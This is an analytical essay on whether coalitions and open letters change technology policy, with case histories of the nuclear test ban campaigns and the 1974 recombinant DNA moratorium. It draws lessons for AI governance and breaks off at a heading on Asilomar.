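# Do Broad Coalitions and Public Declarations Change Technology Policy?

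## What coalitions and declarations can change, and how to tell

Campaigns to restrict a technology often gather people who disagree about most other things and ask them to sign one public statement. Campaigners used this method against nuclear tests in the 1950s and against gene patents and landmines in the 1990s, and have used it against advanced artificial intelligence since 2023. It is less clear how often the method changes a law, a treaty or anyone's conduct.

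Broad coalitions and public declarations sometimes change technology policy, but seldom alone. They can often get people talking about a technology. They help produce a rule much less often, mostly when officials already have their own reasons to act and the signers want something specific enough to write into law. Whether the rule then holds depends largely on things campaigners do not control, such as whether anyone can detect violations. These conclusions are provisional, and the historical record could overturn any of them.

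A heterogeneous coalition is an alliance of groups that normally differ in interest, ideology or profession but act together on one demand. *When politics makes strange bedfellows* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2015), a study of lobbying in the European Union, uses the term "coalition" only for organisations that deliberately cooperate, for instance by swapping information or dividing up the work, and not for those that merely share an opinion. Renewable energy producers and environmental groups sometimes cooperate in this way against the carbon energy sector. A declaration is a short public text, such as an open letter, a petition or a statement of principles, that gets its influence from who signs it.

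Coalitions and declarations can exist separately. A trade association and a charity can lobby a committee together for years without publishing a joint statement. Ten thousand people can sign a web page over a weekend without ever speaking to one another or doing anything further. The signers of a declaration can also all come from one group, such as physicists, in which case its influence depends on that group's standing. When people credit a letter for a law, the lobbyists who worked alongside it may have been responsible, so it helps to check whether there was a coalition, a declaration or both.

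### How they might work

Legislatures have time for only a few subjects, and the most modest thing a campaign can do is get its own subject onto the agenda. It can do this by raising the subject's salience, which is how much attention the public and the press pay to it. This route has the best evidence behind it. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, reviewed a decade of sociological research and concluded that protest has most influence at the agenda-setting stage. But Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006), who studied agenda setting in the US Congress, caution that a place on the agenda does not guarantee a law.

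A lawmaker also wants to know how many people would mind if a bill passed, but cannot see this directly. A signal is an act that lets an observer infer something hidden. Appearing together is hard for two groups that normally fight each other, because they have to coordinate with strangers and their own members may object. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, argues that such an alliance can signal to policymakers that different interests have found common ground. Among 122 coalitions in five European countries, the more diverse ones did better on issues that were salient among lobbyists and worse on issues that were not, which suggests that the signal works only on salient issues. *Strange Bedfellows*, a book on how advocates for the poor lobbied before the US welfare reform of 1996, treats coalitions as a way to pool different kinds of resources as well as to convey information.

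Expert credibility is separate from breadth. Lawmakers who cannot judge a technical claim may ask who is making it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) point to the technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, weapons meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, in the 1950s and 1960s. These experts agreed on concrete policy goals, cultivated American officials and kept up links with Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas credit them with setting the stage for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Their short account leaves out other reasons the two governments may have had, such as the expense of building the defences. It also describes years of personal contact, which involves much more than a list of signatories. Experts can lose their credibility too. In 2003 the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley quarrelled in public, and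 Stix and Maas think the resulting caricature of the field lost it a chance to engage politicians on responsible development.

A declaration also reaches people who might sign the next one. An engineer who doubts an employer's product may keep quiet for years, guessing that colleagues disagree. Suppose each of a hundred people in an office would sign a protest once ten colleagues had signed. Nobody signs, and everyone concludes that the others don't mind. If ten of them sign anyway, the other ninety can follow within the week, because they have learned what their colleagues think, without changing their own minds about the product. A sudden rush of signatures is therefore poor evidence that a letter persuaded anybody.

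Finally, a signature stays on the record. A company director who has signed a warning about a product can expect legislators to quote it at the next hearing, and will find it awkward to oppose a bill on the same point. How awkward depends on the wording, since a text with no specific request doesn't commit its signers to supporting any particular policy.

### Agreeing on what, without agreeing on why

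People who join a coalition for different reasons have to decide what to leave out of its text. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how the parties to a legal dispute settle on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without trying to agree on fundamental principles. An incompletely theorised agreement is one between people who agree on what to do but disagree on why. For example, a drivers' union that wants to protect jobs and a birdwatching society that wants to protect nests could both sign the same ban on delivery drones.

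Stix and Maas recommend the device for AI policy, where some researchers worry mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about much more capable future systems. They think it suits cases where the underlying dispute will not end soon but the practical matter is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement of this kind. Their case depends on the openly stated assumption that a united front influences policy much more than a set of subgroups does. Junk's result on low-salience issues is a reason to doubt that this holds everywhere.

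Stix and Maas also warn that the agreement may break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst, it may settle on something as vague as "responsible development", which officials cannot enforce. De Bruycker and Beyers similarly worry that when businesses and campaign groups form alliances, their compromises may lack a clear policy view.

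This last problem usually gets too little weight. Sunstein's parties agree on particulars and avoid abstractions, but the signers of many declarations agree on an abstraction and put off the particulars, which is where they disagree. A rough test is whether an inspector could tell from the text alone who had broken it. The union and the birdwatchers would pass with "no delivery drones over the town" but not with "drones must serve the community".

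### Five outcomes to keep apart

Arguments about whether a campaign "worked" often go wrong because the two sides have different results in mind. Five are worth separating.

| Outcome | What counts | What people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Coverage, hearings or public concern rise after the campaign acts | A large number of signatures |
| A rule proposed | Someone with the power to do so puts forward a binding text | A minister's promise to look into the matter |
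| A rule adopted | A legislature or regulator enacts it, or enough states ratify it | A bill that clears one chamber |
| Conduct changed | Companies, laboratories or armies stop or alter something they were doing | A ban on something nobody was doing |
| The change lasting | The restraint survives a new government, a new rival or a better version of the technology | A quiet first year |

In *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*, Andrews and Edwards (2004) similarly distinguish between setting the agenda, gaining access to decision-makers, winning favourable policies, shaping how officials carry out those policies, and shifting the long-term priorities of institutions. But Johnson and colleagues found that earlier researchers had looked almost exclusively at whether a law passed.

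The outcomes do not always occur in order. Scientists or firms may observe a moratorium (a temporary halt to some activity) that no law requires, and a government may adopt a rule that it never enforces. Success at one stage can also cause trouble at the next. The Townsend Plan, an American campaign for old-age pensions, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934 by promising $200 a month. According to Amenta and colleagues, opponents used that figure to turn the public against the more modest bill the campaign was sponsoring, and the organisation could not present coherent testimony in Congress. Even so, legislators with its endorsement later raised spending on old-age programmes.

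### Why cause is hard to establish

De Bruycker and Beyers drew on 143 interviews about 72 European legislative proposals and found that salient proposals attract more coalition building. Groups that opposed a proposal were also more likely to form alliances that included both business and campaign groups. Both findings make it harder to measure a coalition's effect by comparing success rates with and without one. An issue that is already prominent may produce a law even without a coalition. Stopping a bill is also usually easier than passing one, so coalitions of opponents will look powerful partly because their task is easier.

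Groups sometimes benefit from policies they hardly campaigned for. Amenta and colleagues cite work by the sociologist John Skrentny on affirmative action rules at the US Labor Department. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from the rules although their organisations had made little effort to get them. White ethnic groups did make an effort but got nothing, because of how policymakers saw them. Anyone who counted only the groups that gained, and assumed that each had fought for its gains, would have wrongly credited those gains to campaigning.

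Researchers also tend to study the movements people remember, which distorts the record. Amenta and colleagues tabulated 45 articles published in leading journals between 2001 and 2009, covering 54 movements or movement organisations. In all but four cases, the researchers had found at least one positive link to a political outcome. But 31 of the 54 cases came from five of the most prominent American movement families, such as labour and black civil rights. Of the 24 analyses of the three most prominent families, 3 found weak influence or none, while 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements found weak, absent or negative influence. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, names some of the large efforts that failed, including the campaign to ratify the Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution and the attempt to prevent the invasion of Iraq.

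In 47 of the 50 positive cases in the same review, the size of the effect depended on another factor, most often which party held power. According to the review, movements also have particular trouble influencing military matters and policies where a great deal of money or power is at stake. Nuclear weapons, landmines and advanced AI all fit at least one of those descriptions, so the average social movement's results probably overstate what a movement can achieve on these technologies.

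Wars, accidents and elections also happen during campaigns. Suppose the drivers' union and the birdwatchers publish their letter against delivery drones in March. In April a drone falls on a playground and breaks a child's arm. In June the town council bans the drones. The timing alone doesn't show whether the letter contributed to the ban.

To judge the letter's effect, we would need to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Neighbouring towns where people read about the accident but wrote no letter of their own give a hint. If most of those towns banned drones by the summer, the letter looks less important.

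The other tool is process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking whether each step it implies appears in the record. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests that differ in how much a pass or a failure proves. Applied to the drones, they run as follows:

- A councillor praises the letter in a speech after the vote. This is a "straw in the wind". Politicians praise letters they ignored, so it raises the odds only a little.
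- The letter must have reached the councillors before they made up their minds. This is a "hoop" that the claim has to jump through. Passing proves little, but if a firm majority already existed in February, the claim is dead.
- Two undecided councillors email the mayor to say they will vote yes because the union and the birdwatchers are on the same side. This is a "smoking gun". Finding it confirms the claim, while its absence does only modest damage, since councillors do not write everything down.
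- Full minutes of a closed meeting show the majority dismissing the accident as a freak and naming the letter as their reason. Evidence like this is "doubly decisive": it confirms one explanation and eliminates the other. Archives seldom hold anything so convenient.

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, and a 2019 addendum to the article notes that rival explanations need not exclude each other. The accident may have made the councillors want to act, and they may have learned from the letter which action was safe. The letter's effect can also differ by outcome. If a councillor had drafted the ban in February, the letter cannot have caused the proposal, but it may still have won the votes for it. Amenta and colleagues argue that a convincing historical claim has to show that the campaign changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that mattered, or how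 quickly or in what way officials carried it out.

### Choosing past technologies to compare

The outcome for AI is still open, so much of the argument relies on older technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of these works acknowledge a basic weakness in the approach, which is that the nuclear age happened only once and history offers no direct counterfactuals. How far a lesson carries over depends mostly on four features.

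Visible victims make a demand easier to explain and harder to refuse. Several of the scholars in Hatz's review contrast the response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 with the present lack of agreement about the risks of AI. A handful of governments or firms can negotiate together and monitor each other afterwards more easily than a large number can. States controlled nuclear technology from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI. However, the advanced chips those companies need come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments also give up a tool more readily when another does the same job, and such a substitute is harder to find for a general-purpose technology than for a single weapon.

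The last feature is how easily outsiders can check compliance. Nuclear material is physical, so inspectors can look for it, while software is easy to copy and hard to see. Hatz reports widespread scepticism about checking AI agreements, but also cites one analysis arguing that it could become as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

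A poor match can still be informative, and Hatz argues that the differences between cases are sometimes what makes the comparison useful. If a broad coalition failed to restrict a technology with visible victims, few makers, good substitutes and easy checks, there is less reason to expect success with a technology that lacks these advantages. A success with these advantages is much weaker evidence about AI than a success without them.

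## The campaign against nuclear tests, 1954–1963 and after

Between 1954 and 1963, scientists, clergy, pacifists, mothers and eventually an American president campaigned against nuclear weapons tests. They won about half of what most of them wanted. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but permits them underground.

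Atmospheric testing had nearly every feature that makes a technology easy to restrict. It had visible victims, only three governments were doing it when talks began in 1958, and other states could detect it from far away. Those three governments could also test most of their weapons underground instead. Underground testing went on for another three decades. It too involved few governments, but it had no visible victims and no obvious substitute, and nobody could agree on how to check for it.

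### Fallout and the first declarations

A nuclear explosion throws radioactive dust, called fallout, into the air, and wind and rain bring it down elsewhere. On 1 March 1954, local time, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, puts its yield at 15 megatons, where the testers had expected 8. Dust fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation played at least some part in the death of one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American test program, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics. Meanwhile, its own internal studies were raising questions about strontium-90, a radioactive element that passes from grass into milk and settles in children's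 bones.

In May 1954 President Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and talked about a moratorium as a way to pressure the Russians. The Bravo test had made him worry about world opinion before any of the famous declarations appeared.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell published the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London in July 1955. Ten scientists had signed it with him, including Albert Einstein, who had died in April. Russell had sought signatories from both sides of the Cold War and recruited the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Leopold Infeld, who worked in Warsaw. They urged governments to renounce war as a way of settling disputes, but inspectors could not have verified such a commitment. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from the two blocs met from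 1957 onwards.

Eighteen West German physicists, among them Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, made a narrower demand in the Göttingen declaration of April 1957. They asked their country to give up nuclear weapons of every kind and said that none of them would help to make, test or use one. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery and was considering them for the new West German army. The physicists could keep their own promise without anyone's permission, but it is hard to show that the declaration changed policy. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to build nuclear weapons, and in March 1958 its parliament cleared the way for the army to carry American ones.

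A month after the Göttingen declaration, the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1954, drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. About two thousand American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a little over 9,000 names from more than 40 countries. He later put the total at 11,021 scientists in 49 countries, which evidently includes people who signed after January.

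The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, was an organisation built around the same demand. It made its debut in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement; Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, wrote it, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Cousins had already helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1956, to campaign on stopping the tests. SANE's pamphlet *A Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Now* lists the physicist Max Born, the cellist Pablo Casals, the novelist François Mauriac and the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer among the honorary sponsors.

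Some of the most effective evidence came from parents. From December 1958 a citizens' committee in St. Louis, which the biologist Barry Commoner helped to found, asked families to send in their children's milk teeth to be tested for strontium-90. Families eventually sent around 300,000. The first results, in November 1961, showed levels rising in children born in the early 1950s, and by the usual account children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much as those born in 1950. The starting level was close to zero, so the ratio is better evidence of where the strontium came from than of how many children it made ill. For the health effects of fallout, Burr and Montford cite a tentative official estimate from 2001 that it may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

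### The pause of 1958–61

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great pressure. In April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked advisers whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation", and worried about losing Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies. According to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, Dulles warned Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" from more tests would be "outweighed by the political losses".

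Scientists inside the government gave other reasons for a halt. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that by the end of 1958 the United States would lead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so a halt would preserve an American advantage. Then experts from East and West met in Geneva and reported that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. The next day, 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did. All three powers hurried through some final tests and then stopped that autumn.

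Wittner calls public concern "a key factor" in this moratorium, and the record supports him. The most senior officials named world opinion as their reason in private meetings, where they had nobody to impress, and that is about as strong as archival evidence usually gets. But the opinion they had in mind was mostly foreign, and the Soviet government was encouraging it. SANE was only nine months old when Eisenhower made the offer. Nobody can really separate how much of the public's alarm came from the declarations and how much came from Bravo and the tests that followed.

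Turning the pause into a treaty was much harder. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site of any suspicious tremor. The Soviets wanted a veto over the visits. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes would look like explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviets correctly disputed the figures. The US Air Force's analysts had badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years.

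The two sides came close to an agreement anyway in the spring of 1960, before the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Paris summit collapsed. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the next spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

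Public opinion had not kept the pause in place. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 77 percent of Americans wanted it to continue in late 1959. Yet *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reports that 82 percent approved of the American decision to resume testing. People could hold both views if they supported a pause only as long as the Russians kept to it too. The renewed tests also brought in new campaigners. On 1 November 1961, women across the United States left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate as Women Strike for Peace. The organisers claimed that 50,000 women took part in some sixty cities, which is probably too high.

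### Investigations and a split

SANE's high point came in May 1960, when thousands filled Madison Square Garden in New York for a rally. Boyer writes that the speakers ranged from the Republican Alfred Landon to the socialist Norman Thomas. SANE's worst crisis began the same week, when Senator Thomas Dodd of the Internal Security Subcommittee publicly accused the movement of harbouring communists. The rally's chief organiser, Henry Abrams, had refused to tell the subcommittee whether he was a communist. Cousins removed Abrams, and SANE's board then voted to bar communists from membership. Pauling resigned as a sponsor in protest, and chapters around New York that refused to screen their members left or lost their charters.

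Dodd's subcommittee also summoned Pauling twice in 1960 and demanded the names of the people who had collected signatures for the 1958 petition. Pauling answered questions about himself but refused to give the names, saying that this would expose younger scientists to reprisals, and the subcommittee dropped the demand. By then he had lost the chairmanship of his division at the California Institute of Technology. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that the Nobel committee announced his Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty took effect. The institute responded coolly, and he soon left.

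When the House Un-American Activities Committee called in Women Strike for Peace in December 1962, the women declined to purge anyone. They brought flowers and babies to the hearing, and much of the press laughed at the committee. SANE's earlier purge was not necessarily a panicked response, since the women faced the committee two and a half years later and had no formal membership list to hand over. Cousins was also about to become useful to a president, which might have been harder for the head of a group with a communist reputation. The purge may have made that possible, but this is a guess.

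### Why there was a treaty in 1963

The idea of banning only the tests that cause fallout came from people who wanted to keep testing. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed it to Dulles in January 1959 as a way to continue underground tests while the dispute over inspections went on. Dulles thought it politically impossible, but Eisenhower offered the Soviets a version that April, and the United States repeated the offer in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it each time and insisted on a complete ban, until he accepted it on 2 July 1963.

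So we mainly need to explain why Moscow changed its mind, and American opinion explains that poorly. If American opinion had been decisive, the treaty should have come in 1959. In a long 1970 essay in the New York Review of Books, the journalist I. F. Stone doubted that public opinion alone would have brought the treaty about. He pointed instead to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China. The quarrel with China fits the timing closely. Soviet talks with the Chinese opened in Moscow on 5 July 1963 and were still going on when talks with the Americans and British opened on 15 July. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the one government refusing to cooperate. The Soviets also feared a West German bomb.

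Kennedy had strategic reasons as well. At a press conference in March 1963, he raised the possibility of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. He and his advisers hoped a treaty would put pressure on China, which was about to become a nuclear power.

The Cuban missile crisis cannot fully explain the test ban treaty. It passes the hoop test, because it came first and frightened both leaders, but the talks then stalled for months over the number of inspections. The Soviets would accept two or three a year, while the Americans asked for eight to ten and Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev's memoirs suggest that compromise would have been hard even on a gap of three inspections, because he feared that any inspectors at all would discover how weak the Soviet position was.

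Verification and the fallout campaign explain equally well why the treaty left out underground tests. Leaving them out removed the need for inspectors, and underground tests put little fallout into milk. The treaty's text is therefore no help in choosing between the two explanations. McCone's memo is slight evidence in favor of verification and the interests of the weapons laboratories.

The best evidence that the campaign influenced policy concerns Cousins himself. In late 1962 Pope John XXIII asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Kennedy used the trip to send word that he wanted a test ban. Cousins went back in April 1963, found Khrushchev furious over the number of inspections, and after six hours got him to concede that there had been an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to make a dramatic speech about peace and drafted material for it. Kennedy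 gave the speech at American University on 10 June, announcing that he had stopped atmospheric tests and that talks would open in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and three weeks later he accepted the limited ban.

Wittner quotes a White House aide, Arthur Schlesinger Jr., as saying that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own. This is strong evidence that Cousins brought about the speech, but weaker evidence that the speech brought about the treaty, since Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had also been corresponding in secret, and the Moscow talks were already agreed. There are two more reasons for caution. Much of what anyone knows about these conversations comes from Cousins's own memoir. And Theodore Sorensen, who wrote the speech, recalled that Kennedy valued Cousins's letter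 partly because a peaceful tone would make Soviet attacks on American policy sound hollow.

Pietrobon (2025), in *Peacemaker in the Cold War*, treats Cousins as an early practitioner of what diplomats now call Track II, in which private citizens work alongside official channels, a role quite different from leading a mass movement. Wittner replies that Cousins carried more weight because he led one. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later went further, giving Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. Wiesner had first-hand knowledge, but he was also an advocate of arms control speaking years afterwards. The fairest reading is probably that campaigners kept a test ban on the American agenda through five bad years and made refusing one embarrassing, while the timing and terms depended on Moscow.

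### The Citizens Committee and the Senate

The constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, and Kennedy was not confident of getting them. In the Oval Office on 9 July, he was already discussing opposition to a treaty from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services (John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, 2007). Negotiators agreed on the text on 25 July, and the three governments signed on 5 August.

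To win Senate support for the test ban treaty, Cousins and the White House put together the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban. Its chairman was James Wadsworth, who had negotiated on the subject for Eisenhower, and its members came from business, the unions, the churches and the sciences. It was a coalition in the strict sense, because people divided up the work. Cousins planned the campaign with congressional leaders and White House officials, and debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known opponent, on television. The Miller Center's *Meetings* catalogue describes a tape of 7 August on which Kennedy thanks the members and goes over their coming advertisements, though a jackhammer drowns out most of the discussion. The committee was unusual for a citizens' group because the president had helped create it to lobby for his own treaty.

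Public opposition to the treaty was almost certainly much lower than suggested by the popular account in which the committee changed the public's mind. Waging Nonviolence (2013) reports that 80 percent of the public opposed the treaty in August 1963, before the committee set to work. But in the Harris poll of 8 July, 73 percent favoured an agreement (47 percent without conditions and 26 percent with some), and only 17 percent were against. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek 1970) cites a survey in which about 13 percent opposed the treaty, while nearly half the women and a fifth of the men had no opinion or had not heard of it.

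Early mail to Congress reportedly ran about fifteen to one against the treaty, and somebody may have later mistaken this count of letters for a poll. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a study of more than 500 surveys on nuclear issues, found that leaders often make a similar mistake and take the views of politically active people for those of the public. If senators did so here, the committee's real job was to show them, after they had been hearing from opponents, that most of the public supported the treaty. It may well have done that, but it did not turn the country around, as has been claimed, because the country was already in favour.

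The administration seems to have worried at least as much about the generals. According to the State Department's *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*, everyone at the meeting agreed that the Senate committees had to hear the military's views. The Joint Chiefs set conditions for their support, and Kennedy met them with four "safeguards": an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of the Soviets. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, then told the Senate that the treaty's military disadvantages were not serious enough to make it unacceptable. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' opposition would have doomed the treaty.

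The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Defeating it would have required fifteen of the eighty to switch. The Council for a Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009) credits the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, with backing the president, and most Republican senators voted yes. Graham argues that public support of 70 to 79 percent deters opponents from challenging a decision. The vote fits that rule, but the earlier bargaining doesn't, because the Chiefs won substantial concessions from the president even though 73 percent of the public supported him.

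Senators had heard two incompatible cases for the treaty. Cousins's committee presented it as a step away from the arms race, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that it would slow the Soviets down and prolong American superiority. This was an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. It lasted for only one vote because the treaty's supporters had never agreed on what should come next.

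### After the fallout stopped

The American, British and Soviet governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, which was a gain for public health. France and China never signed the treaty. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the Pacific up to the mid-1970s, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980.

Underground testing became routine. Boyer writes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. The earlier period included most of the moratorium, which lowered its count, but the increase is still not what people had celebrated in 1963. Stone argued that underground tests helped to perfect missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and called the treaty a bonanza for the military.

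The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

Stone blamed the movement's decline after 1963 on the way campaigners had framed the issue. He argued that strontium-90 in babies' milk had moved people in a way that talk of universal destruction had not, so they stopped campaigning once the milk was safe. He was partly right, because a campaign that defines the harm as fallout has no answer when a government removes the fallout and keeps the bombs. But in the Harris poll, only 10 percent of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting a ban, while 16 percent simply wanted a way to end the tests and 11 percent wanted to end the risk of atomic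 war. The fear that faded after 1963 was largely a fear of war, and relations with Moscow had improved. Boyer adds that the weapons had gone out of sight and that enthusiasm for nuclear power had improved the atom's image. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner also mentions exhaustion and the pull of the movement against the Vietnam War. The focus on health probably sped up the decline, but it is hard to believe that a different focus would have prevented it.

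### The comprehensive ban

The end of the Cold War revived the original demand for an end to all nuclear tests. The main nuclear powers stopped testing one after another in the 1990s, and diplomats in Geneva negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The talks ended without the unanimity that the rules required, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Three of those states have tested since 1996, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017.

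Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Trent Lott, the majority leader, blocked hearings on the treaty for two years. The Arms Control Association's *Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate* quotes the Clinton administration telling the committee that 70 percent of Americans supported the treaty. The Joint Chiefs also supported it. When Lott allowed a vote at short notice in October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, well short of the two-thirds needed for approval.

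That result counts against Graham's rule, and also against the view that the Chiefs decided the matter in 1963. One difference was public attention. A poll by the Pew Research Center (1999) found that 56 percent of men and 43 percent of women had heard at least something about the Senate's vote. Another difference was that opinion divided by party. Democrats disapproved of the rejection by 57 percent to 18, while Republicans split evenly at 37 percent each. Republican senators had little to fear from a majority that was paying little attention and consisted mostly of people who didn't vote for them.

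The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, even though it never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not taken effect. Its laboratories now check their warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Underground testing had no such substitute in 1963, and having one made testing much easier to give up.

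That restraint is now in doubt. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications and reports that Russia blames the United States for the deadlock, although Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both governments threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. In November 2026 Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, warned that a single test could start a "domino effect" (Sputnik, *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”*, 2026). Monitors can detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability, but accusations about much smaller ones are harder for outsiders to settle, as they were in 1959.

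## Scientists who called for a halt to their own research, 1974–2026

Unlike the campaigners against nuclear tests, who had to persuade governments, eleven American scientists appealed to their own colleagues in July 1974. They asked them to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, and the field seems to have done so for seven months. Biologists have since tried to repeat this with edited human embryos and "mirror" bacteria, but have found it harder.

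The 1974 halt concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting and joining DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that carries recombinant DNA copies it each time it divides, so researchers can make many copies of a gene from a frog or a virus.

### The letter and the halt

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object. Berg asked other people for their views and postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made the technique much easier. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg taking calls from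 scientists who wanted materials for "some kind of horror experiment" and had not thought about the dangers.

Biologists at a conference in June 1973 agreed to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of recombinant DNA research. Only a slim majority wanted to publish the request (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee.

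In the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or to the DNA of other viruses. They asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" a third type, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any of the risks and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

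Unlike most declarations, the call for a halt was specific enough for a biologist to tell which experiments were off limits. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the halt "universally observed". That is hard to prove because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but *Distillations* also describes the work stopping around the world.

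The halt was unusually easy to keep. The technique was about a year old and few laboratories could use it. Boyer and Cohen, who had developed it, signed the letter, and newcomers often had to ask people like Berg for materials. One company shipped its enzymes with a printed notice that buyers were not to use them for the experiments in the letter. The NIH paid for most of the research, so a biologist who ignored the letter risked annoying the agency that would decide on the next grant. There was no biotechnology industry yet; Boyer helped to found Genentech in 1976. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments on Berg's list.

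The halt was also short, and everyone knew how it would end. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the letter but suggested the international meeting partly to limit the delay. Scientists in a competitive field can wait seven months if they expect their rivals to wait too. It would have been much harder to persuade them to wait until somebody proved the work safe.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

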